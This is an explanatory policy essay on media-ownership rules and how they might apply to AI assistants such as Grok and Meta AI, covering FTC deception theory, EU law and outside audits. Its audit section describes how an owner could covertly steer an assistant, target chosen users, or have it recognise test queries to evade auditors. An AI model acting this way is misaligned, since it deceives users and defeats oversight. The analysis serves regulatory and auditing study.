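Since 2004, the United States has barred any one company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of households with a television. The measure counts every household with a television in a station's market, whether or not it watches the station, so an unpopular station in New York counts for as much as the city's most popular one. Stations on the UHF band count for only half the households they reach, because their signals used to be weaker. The switch to digital broadcasting in 2009 removed the reason for this discount. The FCC abolished it in 2016 but brought it back a year later.

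Other American limits have weakened. In 2017 the FCC dropped its ban on owning a newspaper and a television station in the same city, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2021. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a rule against owning two of the four most-watched stations in a market. The next month Nexstar, the largest owner of local stations, agreed to buy its rival Tegna. Together their stations would reach about 80% of households, so the deal depended on the FCC waiving or loosening the national cap. None of these rules applies to X or Meta, which don't need a broadcast license to run a social network.

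German law presumes that a private company has dominant opinion power if its channels average 30% of all television viewing over a year. The presumption can start at 25% if the company is also strong in a related media market. The company must then sell channels, give airtime to independent producers or take other steps to reduce its influence. The rule is unusual because it applies even if the company reached 30% without buying other companies.

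A 2005 case shows how hard it is to combine different media in one measure. The publisher Axel Springer wanted to buy ProSiebenSat.1, a television group with about 22% of viewing. The commission that applies the rule had to convert the influence of Springer's newspapers into television audience share. It counted the tabloid *Bild* as 17 points, put the combined group above 42%, and opposed the deal. In 2014 Germany's highest administrative court ruled the refusal unlawful. Converting conversations with Grok into a television equivalent would be at least as contentious.

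Germany was also the first country to impose media-pluralism duties on internet intermediaries, as far as Helberger knew. Since November 2020, services with more than a million monthly users in Germany must disclose the main criteria by which they select and rank content, and they may not systematically disadvantage journalism without a good reason. The law covers services that select other people's journalism and present it to the public, a definition that fits X's feed well but fits a private answer written by an assistant less well. The duties protect publishers from unfair treatment but do not limit how large a share of the audience one intermediary may have.

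### How Britain judged the Fox bid for Sky

The British test has no fixed threshold. When a merger involves news media, a minister can ask whether it would leave enough different people in control of the media serving each audience. Ofcom, the communications regulator, gives a first opinion. The minister can then send the case to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for a full inquiry. After reading the CMA's report, the minister makes the final decision.

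Fox offered £11.7 billion in December 2016 for the 61% of Sky it did not own. The Murdoch family's trust held about 39% of the votes in Fox and about 39% in News Corp, a separate company that published *The Sun*, *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*. The authorities considered this enough to influence both companies. The family already had some influence over Sky through Fox's existing stake, but the purchase would have given Fox complete control and removed the independent shareholders who could limit the family's influence over Sky News.

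Ofcom and the CMA measured how many people used each company's news, its share of all news use, and how many other sources its audience consulted, across television, radio, newspapers and websites combined. The CMA found that the Murdoch family's outlets reached nearly a third of the population. Their combined share of news consumption was well above that of every other provider except the BBC and ITN, which makes the news for several commercial channels.

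The CMA judged that adding Sky News would give the Murdoch family too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda, even though the combined group would have ranked only third. It based this partly on the Murdoch newspapers' influence over politicians and over which subjects other media covered. British law requires television news to be impartial, but as Ofcom had noted, that does little to stop an owner from influencing which stories a channel leads with and which it leaves out. The owner of a social network can similarly influence which posts its feed promotes and which it leaves out, without writing any of them.

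The CMA considered whether to recommend blocking the deal, separating Sky News from the rest of Sky, or letting Fox own Sky News under rules that kept the Murdochs out of its editorial decisions. Fox offered an independent editorial board and guaranteed funding, but these commitments would have needed years of supervision. Sky News also lost money, and Sky had warned in 2017 that it might close the channel if the channel became an obstacle to the deal. A sale therefore had to include a source of funding.

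By then Disney had agreed to buy most of Fox, and it offered to buy Sky News whatever happened to the rest of Sky. The CMA recommended that solution, and the government accepted it in summer 2018 with a commitment to spend at least £100 million a year on the channel for 15 years. The remedy never took effect, because Comcast outbid Fox for Sky that September. The government had not objected to Comcast, which owned no major British news outlet. The regulatory outcome depended on what else each bidder controlled, so officials did not have to judge Fox's politics.

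### The European Media Freedom Act

Since August 2025, Article 22 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) has required every member state to have a test for media mergers that is separate from competition law. Only half of them previously had special rules for such mergers, according to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom.

National authorities must consider how a merger would affect public opinion and the variety of media, "taking into account the online environment". They must also consider the protection of editorial independence, whether the businesses could survive without merging, and the merging companies' other interests. If Musk bought a European newspaper, the authority would have to consider his car and rocket businesses, which have a lot to gain from governments. The Centre found that owners of major outlets often have such mixed interests in 18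 of the 32 countries it monitors, and it judged only four to be free of this risk.

When a merger could affect the wider European market, the national authority must consult a new European Board for Media Services and give its reasons if it rejects the Board's opinion. If the national authority never examines the merger, the Board can publish an opinion anyway. The Board cannot block a deal, so much depends on national regulators. Seipp, Helberger and colleagues (2024), in *Between the cracks*, point to Hungary, where a 2011 law reduced the media authority's independence.

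Article 22 covers deals involving a media service provider or an online platform that gives people access to media content, as the Centre points out. Seipp and colleagues say that the article applies only if a media service provider takes part, but that limit was in the Commission's original proposal and isn't in the final text. *Between the cracks* is still right in its broader complaint that the act requires authorities to consider the online environment without specifying how, and contains little on newsrooms' growing dependence on technology companies for AI.

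Another part of the act gives news outlets some protection from large platforms. Before a platform removes or demotes an outlet's content for breaking the platform's rules, it must normally give reasons and allow the outlet 24 hours to reply. But the outlet must first declare that it meets certain standards, and the platform decides whether to accept the declaration. In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, van Drunen (2026) argues that this arrangement risks entrenching platforms' power over journalism and calls for structural measures instead. Helberger raised a similar concern in 2020 about making platforms the enforcers of public values.

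### Whether an assistant counts

The European Union defines a media service as one whose main purpose, or the main purpose of a separable part, is to provide programs or press publications to the general public. The provider must also have editorial responsibility, meaning effective control over the selection and organization of that content. An AI assistant fits this definition poorly because most people use it for other things, and it writes an answer for one person instead of selecting finished articles for everyone.

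Some of Grok's output comes closer to being a media service. Its replies in X's threads are public, and in 2024 X began using it to write summaries of trending news. The act says that a large platform can count as a media service provider where it exercises editorial control over a section of its service, so a page of such summaries might qualify. SpaceX could reply that no editor chooses the stories. But someone at the company writes the system prompt and decides which sources Grok searches, and these choices can affect the summaries as much as an editor would. The act's wording allows either conclusion.

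An authority would also have to decide whether an assistant's answers count as news consumption. Ofcom usually measures consumption by share of references. It asks people which news sources they use and how often, then adds up the replies. Suppose someone uses the BBC 7 times a week, a newspaper's website 3 times and Grok 10 times. Grok has 10 of the 20 references, or 50%. But if six of Grok's answers relied on BBC reports and four on the newspaper's, crediting the original publishers would give the BBC 13 references (65%), the newspaper 7 (35%) and Grok none.

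Both figures are correct, because the BBC gathered the facts and Grok chose and worded them. Ofcom already faces a milder form of this problem with ITN, which produces news for channels it doesn't own. Ofcom can report shares both by producer and by the service people use. The same approach could work for assistants, but it would require surveys of which assistants people use for news and company records of which sources the answers used.

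Assistants would have a small share at present even on a generous measure, as the rough American estimate of about 1% suggests. But the authorities that examined Sky could have treated a small share as significant if it added to a large one, as Sky News's did. For an integrated owner, the relevant total would be the combined share of the network and the assistant.

Timing is a bigger obstacle than measurement, because reviews under both the British test and Article 22 of the European act start only when companies merge. The European act also uses competition law's definition of a merger, so it has the same gap that let xAI and X combine without review.

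| What the owner does | British test | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Combines a network and an assistant that one person already controls | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Builds an assistant and puts it in its network | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Doubles the assistant's audience | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Buys an AI company that publishes no news | Probably not triggered | Possibly triggered, through the network |
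| Buys a national newspaper | Minister can intervene | Triggered if the effect could be significant |

If Article 22 had applied in 2022, it could have covered Musk's purchase of Twitter, because Twitter gave users access to a great deal of journalism. But an authority reviewing the purchase would have had little basis for predicting Grok. A future sale of X to a new owner could trigger the test, and the authority would then examine Grok as part of its review.

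To address this weakness in the British system, Ofcom recommended in 2012 a review of media plurality every four or five years, which would cover owners that had grown without acquisitions. Governments have not adopted the idea. The European act requires annual monitoring of media concentration, but the resulting report does not give any authority the power to act.

### What Britain has changed

Ofcom has repeatedly drawn attention to online intermediaries, which are the social networks, search engines and other services through which people find news. In 2022 it reported that people who got news mainly through social media were worse at identifying correct facts than those who used television and newspapers. They were also more hostile towards people with different politics and less trusting of democratic institutions. These are correlations, and people with little trust in institutions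 may prefer social media. Ofcom was also concerned that users often don't know why an intermediary has shown them a particular story.

Its recommendations were more cautious than its findings. In 2021 it advised the government to extend the merger test to online news publishers, which would not cover intermediaries. The government began consulting on this in 2024 and said it intended to leave out aggregators and intermediaries because they were less likely to raise public-interest concerns.

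A House of Lords committee criticized that choice in the UK Parliament's *The future of news*. It found the rules "poorly suited" to a market in which AI companies summarize the news, and said that technology firms are "increasingly acting as publishers and may need to be regulated as such". The government had worried about how many companies a wider test would cover. The committee replied that the law could be limited to the largest intermediaries. It also doubted the burden would be great, since a minister would presumably investigate only mergers that raised a public-interest concern. It recommended that the government and Ofcom plan how to bring intermediaries within the ownership rules.

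In 2025 the government went ahead with the narrower reform, which extended the test so that it can apply when a company buys an online news publisher, and set a new limit on foreign states' stakes in British newspapers. Summarizing other publishers' news for users does not by itself subject a company to the test.

The committee's proposal would help if a social network bought an AI company or an AI company bought a social network. It would not cover Meta AI, which Meta built itself, unless Parliament also adopted something like Ofcom's idea of regular reviews.

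### Objections to ownership limits

Fixed thresholds become outdated. The American cap is still based on the reach of television stations, and its UHF discount outlasted the technical reason for it. Germany's 30% threshold applies to television viewing, so a company could have great influence over young people who never watch television and still be far below the threshold. A threshold for AI assistants might become outdated even sooner. If it counted visits to a chatbot's app, it would miss answers that appear in search results, on smart glasses or in a car.

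The British approach avoids this problem by letting officials weigh the evidence in each case, but this makes the law harder to predict and gives politicians more power over media owners. When News Corp made an earlier bid for Sky in 2010, the responsible minister, Vince Cable, told undercover reporters that he had "declared war on Mr Murdoch". The prime minister then gave the decision to Jeremy Hunt, who had privately favored the bid. News Corp withdrew in 2011 amid a scandal over phone hacking at one of its newspapers.

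The American system has the same weakness despite its numerical limits, because the FCC can waive them. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, condemned remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and suggested that stations airing his show could face consequences. Within hours Nexstar, which needed the FCC's approval to buy Tegna, announced that its stations would stop showing the program. Nexstar said the FCC had not influenced its decision. Whether or not that is true, a company waiting for approval has a reason to please the official who grants it.

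This objection is especially serious for an integrated owner. A government that could approve or forbid the owner's mergers might ask for friendlier answers from the owner's assistant, and the public would have trouble noticing the change. Independent regulators and published criteria reduce the risk. The European act requires criteria that are objective and set in advance, but in Britain a minister still makes the final decision.

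Ownership limits may also be unnecessary when people have so many sources. In Kennedy and Prat's survey, Facebook users tended to follow several other sources, and Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers influenced newspapers' slant far more than owners did. Such limits might therefore take a lot of effort and change little of what people read.

The argument that the internet provides pluralism because it carries so much content is stronger for a feed than for an assistant. A feed at least shows posts from many people, whereas an assistant can turn twenty sources into one answer worded by a single company's model. More websites also do not guarantee more reporting. *The EMFA and safeguards to media pluralism* (Albanesi, Bailly and colleagues, 2026) opens with a warning that AI has made low-quality news almost effortless to produce. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom wants the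 Commission's guidelines on Article 22 to state that the mere existence of other content online does not prove pluralism.

Helberger accepts part of the case against the old tools and doubts that limits on audience reach or ownership will be the main tools online. The alternatives in *The Political Power of Platforms* include spreading control over algorithms, creating new kinds of transparency, and separating the infrastructure of social networks from the distribution of content. Under a strict version of that separation, SpaceX could run the network where people post, but other companies would rank the posts and answer questions about them. No European or American law comes close to requiring this.

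## Rules on hidden steering, disclosure and audits

Governments can also let one firm keep both the network and the assistant but regulate how it uses them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceiving consumers, and on July 1, 2026 it proposed treating secret ideological steering of an AI system as a possible violation. The European Union requires the largest networks to assess the risks they pose to elections and to give researchers access to some of their data.

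### The FTC's theory of deception

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that the point mattered to their decisions. It applies this test to AI in five steps:

1. AI companies sell their systems as tools for solving problems. They therefore promise, openly or by implication, the best answer the technology allows.
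2. Users believe the promise and rarely check the answers.
3. A company breaks the promise if it steers answers towards a goal that users did not ask for and would not expect.
4. This matters to users, who may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised or rely on answers that are worse by design.
5. Such a company is therefore probably deceiving its users, unless it has told them clearly what it is doing.

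For the first step, the FTC quotes companies' marketing, including xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that, for the second, the FTC relies on a figure that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC's main example of steering is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices".

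Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the company's motive would not matter to the FTC, which would treat profit, public pressure, employees' politics and compliance with a state law alike. The FTC does not object to honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology, or to blocking illegal content. It would also let a company steer its system if it tells users prominently enough, but a line in the terms of service would not suffice. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a one-time notice that later marketing obscures might not suffice either.

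The wording of such a notice would matter as much as its size. The experiments on warnings suggest that people discount what a model says when they suspect a motive, but not when they are told only that it may be biased. A notice that "our AI may be biased" could therefore meet a legal disclosure requirement while protecting almost no one.

The FTC (2026) voted two to none to publish its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and took comments until July 31. At the end of August, the official record still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. Adopting it would not create a new legal duty. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls a policy statement the FTC's least binding tool, and the FTC would still have to bring a case and prove it. In a letter to FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, TechFreedom (2026) pointed out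 that he has criticized agencies for announcing "de facto rules" in supposedly nonbinding statements.

### Objections to the FTC's proposal

In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that a model has no neutral version for a company to depart from, because it is of little practical use before post-training, when people choose which answers are better. A single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but they see no clear way to call a whole model accurate, just as they see none for a search engine's ranking.

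This is a strong argument against requiring AI companies to be neutral. It is a weaker argument against punishing secret instructions, because the same assistant without the instruction provides a baseline. If an employee tells an assistant to favor one party's candidates, investigators can compare its answers with and without the instruction, without needing to know what a perfectly balanced answer would be. Post-training is harder to judge this way, since thousands of small preferences may produce a slant that nobody wrote down.

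The three groups also say that the FTC's footnotes undermine its claim about what consumers expect. xAI promises "unfiltered answers" from Grok, while Anthropic advertises Claude as safe, accurate and secure. Companies compete on these differences, so it is doubtful that every user understood the same implied promise.

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, trace the 90% figure to a report by Anthropic, in which users checked facts and claims that matter in 8.7% of cases. People may skip checking because they are busy or don't much care, so the figure is weak evidence of what they believe the company is trying to do. Sayyed (2026) makes the related point that the FTC's own policy requires evidence that consumers actually infer an implied claim when its meaning isn't obvious. A survey could supply that evidence, but the FTC did not cite one.

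Szóka and colleagues mainly object that the FTC regulates commercial claims, not the content of news or reference works. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to judge it without judging the news itself. The group thinks "truth-seeking" is the same kind of boast, too vague to prove false. They agree that the FTC could act if an assistant recommended a product because of a hidden payment.

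A case about a diabetes book shows how the FTC could address political steering by AI assistants. The FTC sued the book's publisher, and in 2020 a federal court declined to assess the book's medical theories but let the FTC pursue two advertising claims that were easy to disprove. One was that the method did not involve changing one's diet. Similarly, if a company announced that nobody had instructed its assistant to favor a candidate, and its internal messages showed otherwise, the FTC could prove deception without evaluating any of the assistant's political answers.

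Moriarty (2026), who advised the FTC's previous chair, reads the proposal in much the same way in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Moriarty says the theory covers statements about AI models, not statements by them. Under this theory, a company could openly sell a partisan assistant. Moriarty sees the theory's heavy reliance on implied promises as its weak point. In an earlier case over tractors, the FTC refused to treat silence alone as deception because that would have left the concept with almost no limits.

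The New Republic (2026) objects that the FTC overlooked the company with the best-documented record of steering. The proposal mentions xAI only in its footnote on marketing, despite the changes to Grok's prompt in 2025. For its example of a company that might be tempted to distort facts, it cites a Fox News story about an Anthropic employee's 2023 paper. The omission does not exempt xAI, and the footnote could help a case against it, since it records a promise that Grok would seek the truth. But the FTC chooses whom to sue, and Moriarty notes that it no longer has members from the opposition party who might object to a one-sided choice.

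A later administration could also use the theory for opposite political ends. The joint commenters imagine an FTC that punishes a company for its model's answers on vaccines or climate science. The owner of an assistant would then have a reason to please the administration in power, as media companies do when their mergers are under review.

### What the First Amendment rules out

American law tightly limits any rule that goes beyond prohibiting deception. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* attacked Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. A Florida law gave candidates the right to have such replies printed. Its defenders argued that a few owners had come to control the news, so citizens could no longer respond by starting their own papers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down. It held that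 even when ownership is concentrated, editors decide what goes into a newspaper and how to treat public issues, fairly or not.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social networks could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority also said that a network expresses itself when it chooses which posts to display and how, and that it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance". A law ordering X to show equal numbers of Republican and Democratic posts would therefore almost certainly fail.

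The majority did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. X's current ranking comes closer to this than a feed run on hand-written rules would, because it depends mostly on predictions of what each user will like or reply to. However, X still chooses how to weight those predictions, so a court could find that the ranking reflects X's own judgment.

Whether the First Amendment protects AI output is less settled. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it hands moderation to an AI that decides for itself what counts as hateful. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Neither settles how a court would treat political answers from Grok or Meta AI. The joint commenters think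 AI output is already clearly protected, because courts have protected video games whose content varies with what the player does and users have their own right to receive information.

Under these arguments, a company accused of steering users would have to call the assistant's slant its own editorial choice to claim the strongest free-speech protection. But if it had advertised the assistant as impartial, that defense would help prove that it had misled its users. Calling the slant an accident of training would help the company answer the deception charge but weaken its claim that the slant was its own speech.

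Disclosure rules raise a separate First Amendment problem because they force a company to speak. Courts are most willing to allow this when the required information is purely factual and uncontroversial. A notice that an assistant puts ideology ahead of accuracy does not fit that description well, since a company that post-trained its model for fairness would say the training improved the answers. The joint commenters think a requirement to publish system prompts might survive a legal challenge, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't commit the company to an opinion.

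### Duties under Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, Facebook and Instagram. At least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact, they must assess the risks their services pose, including any negative effect on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

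The DSA requires companies to write down the risks their services pose, which gives regulators claims to test, but it doesn't require feeds to be politically balanced. A company that is steering its users is unlikely to report that as a risk, so oversight depends heavily on what outsiders can find out for themselves.

Two other duties help with that. Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. The largest platforms must also let qualified researchers use publicly accessible data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data if they need it to study these risks. X has published its ranking code, which is more than the rule on explaining criteria requires, but researchers would need the internal data to learn how the trained system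 treats each party.

On December 5, 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X's paid blue checkmark misled users about which accounts X had verified, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these findings concerned political bias, but the third matters for political influence because researchers need to collect posts to measure any political tilt in which ones spread. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

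On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok after users had it produce sexualized images of real people. The Commission wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks before building Grok's features into the network. It also extended its December 2023 investigation of X to cover the move to a ranking system based on Grok's technology. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing such cases, and the Commission took two years to issue a fine in the first investigation, on narrower points.

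### Whether the duties reach an embedded assistant

The Commission's case depends on the DSA covering Grok where X has built it into the platform. That reading seems sound, because a platform must assess risks from the design of its service and "its related systems", and Grok's replies appear in public threads like any other post. Under that reading, X must consider how Grok could affect an election as well as how it could spread illegal images.

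This argument becomes weaker the further an assistant is from a public feed. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and makes it available to the public, and a private conversation in Grok's separate app does not obviously fit that definition. The Commission added WhatsApp to its list of very large platforms in January 2026, but only for Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers, and not for private messaging. Meta AI, perhaps the assistant with the widest reach, answers people on WhatsApp mainly in private chats, so it may be largely outside these duties there but inside them on Instagram.

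The EU's AI Act fills only part of the gap. It classes a system as high-risk if someone intends it to influence how people vote, but a company that covertly steered a general-purpose assistant would not describe its purpose that way.

### How an outside audit would work

Researchers can test for steering without the company's help by asking the same questions repeatedly. They would first write political questions in matched pairs, one about each party, and register them before the test begins. Every day, they would ask the questions in the app, using new accounts, and through the developer interface. People or a separate model would score the answers with the assistant's identity hidden. The researchers would also keep a dated copy of every system prompt that the company publishes or users extract.

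Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100, with 50 as balanced. After a certain date, an assistant's average rises from 50 to 54. The average for rival assistants answering the same questions rises from 50 to 51, perhaps because the news has changed. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 4 − 1 = 3 points. Martin and McCrain used the same logic for Sinclair's stations.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of questions. If the difference has a standard deviation of 10 across questions, then 40 questions give a standard error of 10 ÷ √40 ≈ 1.6 and a 95% interval from −0.1 to 6.1, so chance could explain the rise. With 160 questions, the interval narrows to 1.5–4.5. Asking each question more times makes its score more precise but can't replace a wider range of questions.

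The other records help to locate the cause.

| App's answers | Developer interface's answers | Logged prompt for the app | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Unchanged | Edited that day | The new instruction |
| Shifted | Unchanged | Unchanged | A filter or search setting in the app, or an incomplete log |
| Shifted | Shifted | Unchanged | Post-training or a change in the search tool |

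Auditors need access to the app as well as the developer interface because the two can behave differently. In Convovo's midterm test, the apps declined to answer a question that the models answered through the developer interface.

Auditors who averaged results over many subjects would miss narrow steering. If the company slanted its answers by 20 points on only 4 of the 160 questions, those about regulating AI, the average would move by 4 × 20 ÷ 160 = 0.5 points, well inside the margin of error. To detect it, auditors would have to name the owner's business interests in advance and analyze the questions about them separately.

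Steering aimed at particular users would be even harder to find. Suppose the assistant favors one candidate only when talking to undecided voters in close districts, who make up 2% of users. An audit using new test accounts would find nothing however long it ran, because the accounts would have no posts, contacts or past questions that could lead the company to class them as undecided. Asking 100 randomly chosen volunteers to use their own accounts would help a little. On average, about two of them would be in the targeted group, but there would be a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that none were, and two odd results would be easy to dismiss.

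Auditors could instead build accounts with invented histories, as Morosini and colleagues did on X, and vary one trait at a time, but they would have to guess which trait the company was using. The company might also recognize the test, since few real users ask the same 160 questions every morning. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them. Auditors can reword questions and keep some secret, but they would need internal records to find a rule that applies only to chosen users.

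European regulators can demand such records. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its ranking for the rest of that year, and a year later it ordered X to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026. A permanent rule could require a company to log every change to its prompts, rating guidelines and search settings, along with who approved it. The log could deter employees and owners from making secret changes even if the public never saw it.

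### Published system prompts as a voluntary measure

SpaceX publishes Grok's system prompts and Anthropic publishes those for Claude's apps, though no law requires either to. Publishing them takes little effort and lets outsiders spot a crude instruction within hours. It also seems popular. In a 2026 study cited by the joint commenters, 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

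Publishing the system prompt is a weak safeguard against a determined owner. A company can steer the assistant through post-training and leave the prompt untouched. It can publish a standard text while its software adds other lines for certain users. It can also stop publishing at any time, and Grok's published prompt has already differed from the one in use. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word, could prove that nobody had later rewritten an old prompt, but not that the assistant had received it.

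Publishing Grok's instructions is voluntary, but it may have legal consequences. "These are the instructions Grok receives" is a factual claim about a product, whereas "truth-seeking" is too vague to disprove. If the company knew the claim about the instructions was false, the FTC could probably treat it as deception under existing law, without adopting the proposed statement or deciding what a balanced answer looks like.
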